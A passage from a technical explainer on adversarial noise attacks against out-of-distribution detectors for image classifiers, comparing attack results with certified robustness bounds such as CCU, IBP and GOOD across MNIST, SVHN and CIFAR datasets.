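| Mahalanobis | 100.0 / 100.0 / 11.7 | 99.1 / 100.0 / 18.8 | 97.8 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 94.3 / 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 / 100.0 / 35.2 | 97.6 / 100.0 / 35.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.1 / 100.0 / 2.5 |
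| ACET | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 3.0 / 96.5 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 3.5 / 95.8 |
| CCU | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |

The attack succeeded in all 4,000 attempts against the first four detectors, each time finding an image that scored above the median test image. It succeeded 13 times in 1,000 against ACET and never against CCU.

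A detector's AUC on plain noise is almost no guide to its AUC on adversarial noise. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis scoring has an AUC of 100.0% on uniform noise, the same as ACET and CCU. After the attack, its AUC is 0.0%, while ACET's is 99.9%. Outlier exposure also falls to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, but it falls less far on the two greyscale datasets. An AUC of about 35% means that the average adversarial noise image outscored about 65% of the real images.

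Meinke and Hein say that most models fail "in a small neighborhood around the noise point". But in their appendix they describe the same regions as large and say that the images found there are sometimes quite far from the original noise. The appendix description is more accurate, so the table shows that the detectors fail somewhere in a broad region around static, which is a weaker claim than failing right next to it.

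For plain confidence, the AUCs under attack are close to the 0.0% to 3.5% that Hein and colleagues reported for their earlier box attack. The two studies' results differ more on noise without an attack. For smoothed noise on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's AUC was 82.7% in the first study and 96.5% in the second.

### Why confidence is easy to raise

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by noting that a classifier adds up small contributions from thousands of pixels, and the same reasoning applies to noise. Suppose the top logit's lead over a rival depends linearly on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, with weights of ±0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.3 in the direction that increases the lead raises it by 9.2. Changing each pixel by 0.3 in a random direction typically moves the lead by only about 0.17, because most of the contributions cancel. If the lead over each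 of the nine rivals grew from zero to 9.2, the top class's probability would rise from 10% to 99.9%.

Random sampling therefore almost never finds the images that a gradient search finds in a few steps. In ODIN's original evaluation, Liang and colleagues tested 10,000 uniform noise images, and the detector accepted none of them with a CIFAR-10 network. Meinke and Hein started their search from 200 such images, and ODIN accepted the resulting image every time. The linear account is an inference here, because a real network is only piecewise linear and neither group measured how much of the rise this account explains.

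ODIN's temperature can't undo the rise, because dividing the logits by $T$ shrinks the top logit's lead over each other logit by the same factor. If a noise image's leads, sorted by size, are all larger than a real image's, the noise image will score higher at every temperature. ODIN's input step pushes the noise further in the same direction as the attack.

In the table, ODIN does better than plain confidence on plain noise for all five datasets, but it never does better under attack. ODIN's failure under attack is therefore a measured result. The argument about leads explains why temperature offers no defence, but Meinke and Hein didn't test the temperature and the input step separately, so we don't know how much each contributes to the failure.

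### Why a distance in feature space can be driven down

Mahalanobis scoring should be harder to fool, because the features have to lie close to those of a training class. But very different images can meet this condition, because a standard 18-layer ResNet reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 512 features, and an attack can search for such images by following the gradient of the distance. Greyscale images have only 784 pixel values, which may partly explain why Mahalanobis scoring had an AUC of 11.7% on MNIST and 18.8% on FashionMNIST but 0.0% on the colour datasets. However, the attack regions also differ between datasets, and the MNIST network was smaller.

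An AUC of 0.0% means that the noise ended up closer to a class average than practically all the real images. This follows from how distances behave in many dimensions. Suppose the 512 features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution, as the method assumes. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a real image to its class average then has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. Fewer than one real image in a thousand has a squared distance below 400, so almost none lie near the centre of the class, where the score is highest. An attack that reduces the noise's squared distance to 400 gives it a higher score than nearly all real images, without making it resemble a typical member of the class.

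Meinke and Hein didn't investigate this mechanism, but a recent experiment tests its main step. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from real photographs instead of noise. The attack must move each image at least a set distance from the original while the network keeps its original, correct label. At large distances, the images look like coloured static. Five people in a pilot study recognised only 8% to 9% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, while the ResNet-18 still classified all of them correctly with a confidence near 1.

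Borji set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 5% of unaltered images. Plain confidence flagged none of the altered images, and Mahalanobis scoring flagged all of them. Then Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective:

$$\text{loss}(u) = -\log p_y(u) + \lambda\, d_{\text{Maha}}(u).$$

With $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.02, the detector flagged none of the images. At least 99% of them kept their label, and the alterations were as large as before. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on separate data, also flagged none. Since the network and the detector stayed the same, the drop in detection rate from 100% to 0% must come from including the distance in the objective.

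Borji also attacked two layers at once and evaded every Mahalanobis-type detector tested on either layer. This suggests that combining scores from several layers, as in the version Meinke and Hein had to leave out, doesn't stop an attack, though the full method uses more than two layers. The starting image also matters, because an attack has to move a noise image's features close to a class average, where a photograph's features already are.

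### Why training on sampled outliers isn't enough

Outlier exposure trains a network to give low confidence on each outlier in the training set. The training loss does not cover the images between those outliers, and there are far too many of them to sample. Having a training image within 0.1 of every valid CIFAR-sized image in every pixel would take at least $5^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Because networks generalise, they need far fewer in practice to give low confidence on typical noise, but the attack searches for exceptions where confidence is still high.

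Hein and colleagues had tested this explanation directly before Meinke and Hein's comparison. They trained three networks on each of four datasets. The first was trained normally, the second was also trained to give low confidence on smoothed noise, and the third used ACET, which added the search around each noise image. The second and third networks used the same kind of noise in the same proportion, so the search was the only intended difference between them. The table gives the networks' AUCs in per cent.

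| Dataset | Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Smoothed noise | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial noise | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | Smoothed noise | 94.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | Adversarial noise | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 67.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
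| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial noise | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

On SVHN, both noise training and ACET reach an AUROC of 1.000 on smoothed noise. On adversarial noise, noise training falls to 0.062, while ACET stays at 1.000. At the threshold that accepts 95% of SVHN images, the noise-trained network accepts 94.0% of the adversarial noise and ACET accepts none. Classification error is 3.50% with noise training and 3.52% with ACET, so ACET's added robustness comes with almost no loss of accuracy.

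On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network's AUC under attack is even slightly below that of the ordinary network.

The MNIST results show the opposite pattern, and Hein and colleagues don't explain why. A digit network may learn to reject every grey background. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, and an attack limited to 0.3 per pixel can't turn a mid-grey background black, so this rule would keep the network safe throughout the box. This is a guess, but it would also explain why outlier exposure failed on MNIST in the later comparison, where the ellipsoid allowed larger changes to broad areas of the image and the training outliers were photographs.

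This experiment supports the general claim that low confidence at sampled points doesn't extend to the points around them. Meinke and Hein trained outlier exposure on tiny images instead of noise, so this isn't an exact test of that method.

### ACET retrained on uniform noise

In Hein and colleagues' experiment, the attack at test time covered the same kind of ground as ACET's training. Meinke and Hein's test did not, for either of their ACET versions. ACET2, which they had trained in a box around uniform noise, still had an AUC of 100.0% on plain uniform noise for all five datasets. Under attack, it did much worse than the main version on three of them:

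| Dataset | Success rate, ACET | Success rate, ACET2 | AUC, ACET | AUC, ACET2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 64.5 | 99.9 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.5 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 14.6 |

Meinke and Hein's explanation is the mismatch between the ellipsoid and ACET2's box. For example, an attack might try to make the left half of a noise image bright and the right half dark. Inside the box, the average brightness of each half can change by at most 0.3. The ellipsoid is long in such directions, so it can allow a much larger change, producing images unlike any ACET2 was trained on.

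They present the mismatch as an explanation but didn't test it separately. One way to test it would be to attack ACET2 inside its own box, where ACET2 should resist the attack if the explanation is right. Hein and colleagues' results make this likely, since their ACET networks had AUCs of at least 99.2% when attacked in the kind of box they had trained on. But this evidence is indirect, because those were different networks, trained around smoothed noise.

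Comparing three of Meinke and Hein's detectors helps explain why the main ACET version succeeded. Outlier exposure trained on tiny images without a search and failed on all five datasets. ACET2 trained with a search, but around uniform noise, and failed on three. The main ACET version combined tiny images with a search and succeeded almost everywhere, whereas neither was enough alone for the colour datasets.

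A plausible reason is that the ellipsoid leads from static towards images with broad patches of light and dark, which tiny images also have. Training around tiny images may therefore lower the network's confidence on the kind of structure the attack adds, while the search covers images between the sampled ones. Training ACET around smoothed noise, which has broad blotches but no objects, would be a good way to check this. Hein and colleagues trained it that way, but nobody in either study ran the ellipsoid attack on the resulting network.

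### Why CCU holds

Explaining CCU's result takes less guesswork, because its densities provably keep the confidence low throughout the region, however confident its classifier becomes. Outlier exposure, which lacks these densities, failed on every dataset.

The measured AUC of 100.0% is higher than the proof guarantees. Meinke and Hein calculate that if the confidence in every region reached the proved limit, CCU's AUC would be 99.92% on SVHN, 94.71% on CIFAR-10 and 98.70% on CIFAR-100. These values are below 100% because some real test images have confidence below that limit.

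According to the appendix, CCU's worst-case AUCs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still exceed every other method's measured AUC. This is true for CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10, where ACET's AUC is 99.9% in the paper's own results. The appendix also describes ACET's AUC on SVHN as perfect, but it is 96.5% in the main results. CCU's guaranteed AUC is therefore higher than ACET's measured AUC on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and lower on CIFAR-10.

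CCU's advantage depends on the shape of the region, and later certified detectors use the per-pixel box instead. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) replaces CCU's densities with a separate network that distinguishes in-distribution from OOD images and has a provable limit on its output. The resulting confidence bounds hold in boxes around OOD images, even when those images resemble the training data.

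### Detectors that fail before the attack

The other four methods are less consistent. Two of them fail on CIFAR-100 even without an attack. On uniform noise, evidential deep learning has an AUC of 29.8% and the deep ensemble 36.6%, so both usually give the noise a higher score than a real photograph. The plain confidence of a single network has an AUC of 93.3%.

These AUCs also imply a high error rate at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of real images. At that threshold, a detector with an AUC of 36.6% must accept at least 61% of the noise. For evidential deep learning, the minimum is 69%.

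The ensemble's failure is particularly odd because averaging should help when networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The average probability of a class can exceed 80% only if at least four of the five networks each give that class more than half of their probability. The ensemble can therefore be highly confident on static only if the networks make the same mistake. They apparently didn't on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble's AUC is 96.6%.

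Meinke and Hein offer no explanation. One likely factor is that uniform noise images are so alike in their coarse features that a network may respond to all of them in nearly the same way. Testing on thousands of them then resembles testing on one image many times. The AUC is terrible if the network happens to be confident on these images and close to 100% if it isn't. Retraining the network from a different random start could change the result, but neither study reports trying this.

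The GAN-based method fits this pattern. On plain uniform noise, its AUC is 100.0% on CIFAR-100 but only 73.0% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it is perfect on SVHN, with an attack success rate of 0.0% and an AUC of 100.0%, but it fails on CIFAR-10, with 100.0% and 25.3%. Its AUC on CIFAR-100 falls to 15.3%. Its training doesn't target regions around noise, since the generator produces images near the in-distribution data. The SVHN result may reflect a real property of that network, or the attack may have lacked a useful gradient. Without a stronger attack or a second training run, it's hard to credit the method itself for that result.

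Monte Carlo dropout did poorly on plain noise, with AUCs from 62.0% to 93.3%, but the attack didn't always succeed against it. The attack's success rate was 72.5% on FashionMNIST, 73.5% on SVHN, and at least 90% on the other three datasets. Dropout's AUC under attack stayed below 50% on all five.

Plain noise is still a useful first check because a detector can fail it. *In or Out?* (2023) extends this idea with 17 "unit tests" for ImageNet detectors, each made of 400 simple synthetic images. It suggests counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images, and reporting the number of failures separately from the results on photographs. Some detectors mostly passed the test with single-coloured images but failed completely on black ones, a weakness that an average over all synthetic images would have hidden. By the 10% rule, the deep ensemble and evidential deep learning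 would fail a uniform noise test on CIFAR-100.

In *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish random noise from fooling images of the kind Nguyen and colleagues evolved. They reviewed ten earlier detection methods, including plain confidence, ODIN, outlier exposure and Mahalanobis scoring, and found that none had been designed for fooling images.

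### Noise attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

The evidence suggests that ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't involve noise, doesn't make it harder to raise a classifier's confidence on noise. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) followed the gradient upward from random noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both the unprotected and the adversarially trained networks assigned unrecognisable noise to a class with about 99.99% confidence. The study argues that a robust model should either give such an image low confidence or become confident only once the noise has turned into something recognisable, but these models did neither.

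Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, ran a more controlled version of the test. They started from uniform noise and maximised the confidence within a box of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and only 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified test images, and measured the share of adversarial noise images that passed it:

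| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 87.1 | 83.3 |
| Adversarial, half of each batch | 100.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial, whole batch | 100.0 | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial (CCAT) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training lowered the rate by at most 11 points. Three other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which Stutz and colleagues took from earlier work, had rates between 76.2% and 78.5%. These figures aren't comparable with Meinke and Hein's success rates, because the threshold is much lower than the median. Some of the noise might have passed the threshold without an attack, but Stutz and colleagues give no figures for plain noise to check this.

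CCAT, their own method, changes what the network should answer as an image moves away from a training example. Ordinary adversarial training demands full confidence in the correct class throughout the box. CCAT gives the correct class a weight of

$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

and divides the rest equally among all the classes. A tenth of the way to the edge of the box, the weight is 0.35. Halfway there it is 0.001, so the target is almost uniform. The network never trains on noise, but it learns that confidence should fade quickly with distance from real examples, and this habit carries over to static. Its error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% or 19.4% for adversarial training.

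So searching around noise during training, as ACET does, isn't the only way to pass a noise attack. But CCAT's perfect result on the colour datasets was against an attack confined to a box ten times narrower than the one Hein and colleagues used, and Stutz and colleagues didn't try the larger ellipsoid.

The results from Stutz and colleagues for Mahalanobis scoring seem to contradict the main comparison. Mahalanobis scoring accepted 0.0% of their adversarial noise on SVHN and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, whereas Meinke and Hein's attack succeeded against it every time. The main reason is probably that Stutz and colleagues attacked it only through the classifier's loss and confidence, not through the distance the detector uses. The regions and networks also differed, but the attack's target is the most convincing explanation because detection fell from 100% to 0% when Borji changed only the objective.

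No one seems to have published a repeat of the ten-method noise comparison on current architectures. Borji's study comes closest, though its images start as photographs and may keep traces of them. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 that resisted 45% of conventional attacks still gave the original label to every heavily altered image. When the attack was not designed to evade it, Mahalanobis scoring flagged 100% of the altered images on the ResNet but only 43% to 50% on a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective evaded the detector on the transformer too. In tests on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-152 stayed fully confident on its altered images, so plain confidence scoring flagged none of them.

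## Checking whether a low success rate reflects a weak attack

If the success rate is zero, either the detector gives low scores throughout the attack region or the search missed the images that score high. A high success rate is easier to interpret, because every success comes with an image. However the attacker found the image, anyone can run it through the detector, compare its score with the median and confirm that it lies inside the region.

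The measured results are therefore one-sided limits. For noise image $j$, let $a_j$ be the highest score the attack found and $s_j^*$ the highest score anywhere in the region. Since $a_j \le s_j^*$,

$$\text{SR}_{\text{measured}} \le \text{SR}_{\text{true}}, \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} \ge \text{AUC}_{\text{true}}$$

for the noise images in the test. Take again the five real images that score 0.60, 0.80, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Suppose the attack on one noise image stops at 0.70, but its region also contains an image that scores 0.97. The tester records a failed attack, with 80% of the real images scoring higher. A perfect search would have succeeded, and only 40% of the real images would have scored higher.

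In the ten-method comparison, the attack succeeded every time against plain confidence, ODIN, Mahalanobis scoring and outlier exposure. A better attack could only lower their AUCs further, so these poor results are final. ACET's good results and the GAN-based method's perfect score on SVHN are provisional, because a better attack might lower them.

### How a detector can defeat the search

PGD follows the gradient, so it stops where the gradient is zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this is more likely around OOD images than around in-distribution ones. An accurate classifier's output is unlikely to be constant over a whole region around an in-distribution image, but around an OOD image, every neuron in some layer may receive a negative input. The ReLUs in that layer then all return zero, so small changes to the pixels don't affect the output and PGD makes no progress, even with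 500 steps.

A made-up example shows how random restarts can fail to expose a weak detector. Suppose a ten-class network's output depends only on an image's average brightness $b$, and its top logit exceeds the other nine by $50\max(0,\, b - 0.6)$. Uniform noise has an average brightness of about 0.5, so the confidence is 10% and the gradient is zero. If the attack can change each pixel by up to 0.3, raising every pixel as far as possible brings the average to about 0.755 and the confidence to 99.6%. But a random starting point within this limit raises some pixels and lowers others, so its average brightness is still about 0.5. Fifty random restarts would all begin where the gradient is zero, and the detector would appear perfectly robust.

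Limited numerical precision can also flatten a score. In the earlier example with one density bump of each kind, the noise image was 30 units from both centres and the bumps had widths of 1 and 2. The ratio of the in-distribution density to the OOD density is then $e^{-337.5}$, or about $10^{-147}$. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit floating-point format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computed ratio is zero and the computed confidence is exactly $1/M$. An attack that starts there has no direction to follow. If the same happens in a real CCU model, the attack's failure is only weak evidence of robustness, and the support for CCU has to come from its proof.

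Preprocessing can also remove the gradient. If a detector rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels before scoring the image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though rounding hardly changes which images score high. In other detectors the gradient exists but is misleading. A detector that adds fresh random noise at every evaluation gives a slightly different gradient each time, so the attacker may find an image whose high score disappears when the noise changes. Researchers call all of these effects gradient masking.

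### Strengthening the search

The easiest check is to run the same attack for longer and plot the success rate against the number of steps and restarts. If the curve is still rising at the end, the search was too short. If it has levelled off, more steps or restarts will add little. When 50 independent runs on one image all fail, the share of starting points that lead to success is probably below 5.8%, because at that share 50 runs would all fail only 5% of the time. With five runs, the bound is 45%. A levelled-off curve doesn't rule out masking, since the success rate against the brightness detector above would stay at zero however long the attack ran.

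Trying new kinds of starting point is more informative. On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that random starts within 0.3 of the image often put the attack on their own method, GOOD, in a flat area with no gradient. They started within 0.01 of the original image instead, but many images still had no gradient, so they added a third kind of start that increases the contrast as far as the region allows. With a limit of 0.3, it sets every pixel above 0.7 to full brightness and lowers the others by 0.3, stopping at black. The attack then takes 200 steps and undoes any step that fails to raise the confidence, because one long step could return it to a flat area.

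When the score is saturated, maximising the top logit's lead over the others instead of the probability helps. Attacking each class separately also helps, because another class may be able to reach a higher score than the one that starts highest.

Two further checks need no gradient from the detector under test. A gradient-free attack tries changes and keeps those that raise the score, which takes many more evaluations but isn't affected by flat or misleading gradients in the same way. A transfer attack takes images that fooled other detectors and runs them through this one. Bitterwolf and colleagues collected the best images found against all their models and used them as starting points for a further attack on each model. One of these models was trained with CEDA, which Hein and colleagues had applied to plain noise. Without the transferred images, it appeared much more robust than it was.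 Outlier exposure has a very similar training objective but did not show this effect, so gradient masking is hard to predict from a description of the method.

Enlarging the region tests the attack as well as the detector. A larger region that contains the smaller one includes every image the attacker could already reach, so the true success rate can't fall as the region grows. If the measured rate falls, the search is missing images that would succeed. At the extreme, the region includes every valid image, and half of the real test images score above the median by definition, so a 0% success rate there means the attack failed to find any of them.

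Changing the region the attack searches can also change the result. On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked uniform noise within a box of 0.3 per pixel, and outlier exposure had an AUC of 100.0%. Within Meinke and Hein's ellipsoids, its AUC was 35.2%. Testing only within the box would have made the detector look perfect. The two groups trained different networks, so the region may not explain the whole gap.

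The last check is whether the attack targeted the score the detector uses. Borji's attack on Mahalanobis scoring, described above, failed completely until the distance was added to its objective, and then it succeeded completely. If a detector has several parts, the attack has to include all of them, along with any preprocessing.

Even thorough checks leave some doubt. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 500-step attacks from five random starts, added the transferred images and, on MNIST, the contrast attack, and kept the worst result for each image. They still warn that their figures may overestimate the robustness of some methods.

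### The GAN-based network on SVHN

Meinke and Hein's attack never succeeded against the GAN-based network on SVHN, and the AUC stayed at 100.0%. On the other four datasets, the attack's success rate against the GAN-based method was between 43.5% and 100.0%. Nothing in the GAN-based method's design explains why SVHN should be different, so this result most needs checking.

The attack had already made 10,000 runs, 50 from each of 200 noise images, so more restarts of the same kind are the least promising check. Every run began at a random point in the ellipsoid. If the attack drew these points uniformly, each would typically lie only about 1/55 of the way to the edge along any given axis, because a random displacement spreads over 3,072 directions. The ellipsoid's greatest advantage is that it allows large changes in overall brightness and broad patches, and the random starts would have covered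 little of that range. Starting points spaced along the longest axes would cover it directly.

The tester could also check the existing runs by recording the size of the gradient at each start and how much the confidence changed between the first and last steps. If the confidence never changed, the search effectively never started. An AUC of 100.0% would fit either this explanation or a robust network equally well, since it means only that the noise images had lower confidence than practically every house-number image.

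Transfer attacks would take very little computation. CCU determined the regions for all ten methods, so an image found by attacking one detector is also a valid attack on any other detector for the same starting noise image. The attack on the dropout network, which is also a VGG, succeeded for 147 of 200 noise images (73.5%). But its images were chosen to lower a variance, so a better source would be a plain VGG attacked through its confidence. The tester could also move in a straight line from a noise image towards a real house number and record the confidence along the way, which requires no gradient.

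Meinke and Hein describe only the PGD attack and report none of these checks. They also have no certificate for this network, so the true AUC in these regions could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The success rate of 0.0% means only that this search failed.

### Certificates as the other limit

A certificate limits the score from the other side. If $c_j$ is a proved upper bound on the score in the region around noise image $j$, then

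$$a_j \le s_j^* \le c_j.$$

Replacing the attack's scores by these bounds gives the guaranteed AUC, which the true AUC can't fall below:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{guaranteed}} \le \text{AUC}_{\text{true}} \le \text{AUC}_{\text{measured}}.$$

For CCU the calculation is short, because Meinke and Hein chose each radius so that the bound comes to $1.1/M$ for every noise image. On CIFAR-10 this is 11%. Of the 10,000 test images, 529 have a confidence below 11%, and the worst case counts each of them as losing to every noise image. The remaining 9,471 score higher than any image in any of the regions. The guaranteed AUC is therefore

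$$\frac{10{,}000 - 529}{10{,}000} = 94.71\%.$$

The same count gives a guaranteed AUC of 98.70% on CIFAR-100, where 130 of 10,000 test images fall below the bound of 1.1%. On SVHN, 20 of 26,032 test images fall below the bound of 11%, so the guaranteed AUC is 99.92%. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, no test image falls below the bound, so the guaranteed AUC is 100%.

On CIFAR-10, CCU's true AUC for these 200 regions must then lie between 94.71% and the measured 100.0%. For ACET, the attack gives an upper bound of 99.9%, but there is no useful lower bound. Meinke and Hein expect CCU's true value to be near the top of its range because the lower bound is conservative.

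A certificate rules out a weak attack as the reason for a low success rate, but the test's other limitations remain. The certificate covers only 200 noise images and the regions around them, and it applies only to the trained network for which the bound was computed.

### Interval bound propagation

CCU obtains its bound from density models, so the method doesn't work for an ordinary network. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation (IBP), an existing technique that works directly on a network's layers. It starts with an interval for each pixel, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for a value of 0.5 and a limit of 0.1. From these it computes an interval for every neuron in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the logits.

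For a layer with weights $W$, constants $b$ and ReLU function $\sigma$, let $W^+$ contain the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the layer's inputs lie between $\underline z$ and $\overline z$, its outputs lie between

$$\sigma\big(W^+\underline z + W^-\overline z + b\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\big(W^+\overline z + W^-\underline z + b\big).$$

To calculate the output's upper limit, use the input's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

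The intervals are always valid but often too wide. Suppose two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the network has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5).$$

IBP finds that $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2 and $h_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7. If class 1 leads class 2 by $2h_1 - h_2$, the upper bound on this lead is $2 \times 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.1$. The largest lead for any image in the box is $-0.1$, so class 1 never wins. The bound is too high because IBP doesn't track which pixel values produce each extreme. $h_1$ is largest at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, but $h_2$ is smallest when both pixels are 0.4. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the true maximum grows from layer to layer.

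From the bounds $D_{kl}$ on the lead of each class $k$ over each class $l$, with $D_{kk} = 0$, the confidence bound follows directly:

$$\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\, \max_k\, p_k(u) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-D_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, a limit of 1 on every lead keeps the confidence below 23.2%. A limit of 5 allows 94.3%, which is nearly useless. An ordinary network's bounds are much looser still, so IBP proves nothing about it. This is why GOOD, short for "guaranteed out-of-distribution detection", trains the network to make the bounds small. For each OOD training image it adds the loss

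$$\log\!\left(\tfrac12 D_{\max}^2 + 1\right),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest of the bounds. The logarithm keeps the loss manageable early in training, when $D_{\max}$ is enormous. A bound of 1,000 contributes only 13.1. Bitterwolf and colleagues also increase the size of the box and the weight of this loss gradually, because otherwise the network may give uniform predictions for every image, including real ones, and never recover.

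### Clean, adversarial and guaranteed AUC

For every network, Bitterwolf and colleagues report the AUC on unaltered OOD images (clean), the AUC after their attacks (adversarial), and the AUC computed from the IBP bounds (guaranteed). Each pixel may change by at most 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

When GOOD trains on the bound for every OOD image, its guaranteed AUC on uniform noise is 100.0% for MNIST, 99.8% for SVHN and 99.0% for CIFAR-10. The SVHN model also has a guaranteed AUC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 photographs. Its adversarial AUC there is 97.7%, so the true worst-case AUC lies between these two close values. The model's classification accuracy is 96.3%, slightly higher than the 95.5% of an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

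Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is harder, and here the guarantee involves a trade-off. For GOOD, the percentages in the first column are the share of OOD images in each training batch to which the method applies the bound. It picks the images with the lowest bounds and trains for low confidence on the rest without considering the points around them.

| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
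|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| CCU | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, 20% | 90.3 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| GOOD, 60% | 88.6 | 42.6 | 34.9 |
| GOOD, 80% | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, 100% | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

As the share rises from 20% to 100%, the guaranteed AUC rises from 11.8% to 54.2% and the clean AUC falls from 90.3% to 70.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the fall in clean AUC to the training images. They removed the two CIFAR datasets from 80 Million Tiny Images, but the collection still contained other pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. A network that must guarantee low confidence around a picture of a dog will also give lower confidence on CIFAR-10 dogs. Excluding the hardest fifth of each batch avoids much of this conflict, and Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the 80% version the best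 compromise. Its accuracy is 90.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

The 80% version of GOOD has a guaranteed AUC of 42.3%, which is a lower limit on its AUC under attack. Outlier exposure's adversarial AUC of 11.0% is an upper limit on its own AUC under the strongest possible attack. GOOD is therefore more robust here, and a better attack couldn't reverse that ranking, which attack results alone couldn't establish. The guaranteed figures use the full test sets and the attacks only 1,000 images, but a gap of 31 points is far too large to be sampling error. An AUC of 42.3% is still worse than chance, so the guarantee doesn't make GOOD a usable detector for attacked CIFAR-100 images.

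Sometimes the limits are too far apart to be informative. When handwritten letters are the out-of-distribution data for an MNIST network, the 100% version has a clean AUC of 99.0%, an adversarial AUC of 53.8% and a guaranteed AUC of 3.3%. Its AUC under the worst changes of 0.3 per pixel could therefore be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%.

### ACET and CCU in a per-pixel box

ACET's guaranteed AUC of 0.0% means only that IBP can't prove anything about this network's robustness. Under attack, ACET's AUC of 74.5% is the highest in the table, and on SVHN it kept 99.4% against CIFAR-100. If these attacks came close to the worst case, ACET is much more robust than GOOD on CIFAR-10, but if they didn't, its true AUC could be lower than GOOD's guaranteed one. The attacks included images transferred from the other models, so it is more credible that they came close than it would be after PGD alone.

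CCU's zero has a different cause, because CCU does come with a proof. The proof covers ellipsoids, so to say something about a box, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to find an ellipsoid large enough to contain it. A corner of a box with limit $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon\sqrt d$ from the centre. If the corner lies in the direction of the ellipsoid's shortest axis, the required radius is

$$R = \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

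where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $C$ in CCU's distance. (Their appendix refers to the largest eigenvalue of $C$, but the distance uses the inverse of $C$, so the smallest one determines the radius.)

This ellipsoid is very large. For a CIFAR image and a limit of 0.01, the corner is 0.55 from the centre. If the smallest eigenvalue is at its floor of a millionth of the largest, the longest axis is a thousand times the shortest, and the ellipsoid extends 554 from its centre along that axis. Opposite corners of the space of valid images are only 55 apart. The bound for such a region is useless, and even around uniform noise it was higher than CCU's confidence on any test image.

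Under attack, CCU kept an AUC of 100.0% in the boxes around uniform noise for all three datasets, including the box of 0.3 on MNIST. No one has found a failure there, but CCU's proof doesn't exclude one. The attacks succeeded around photographs, where CCU's AUC was 23.3% on CIFAR-100 images and 14.8% on SVHN images, and these numbers can only overstate its robustness. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the missing guarantees around noise to the mismatch between the regions.

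### Smoothing the score

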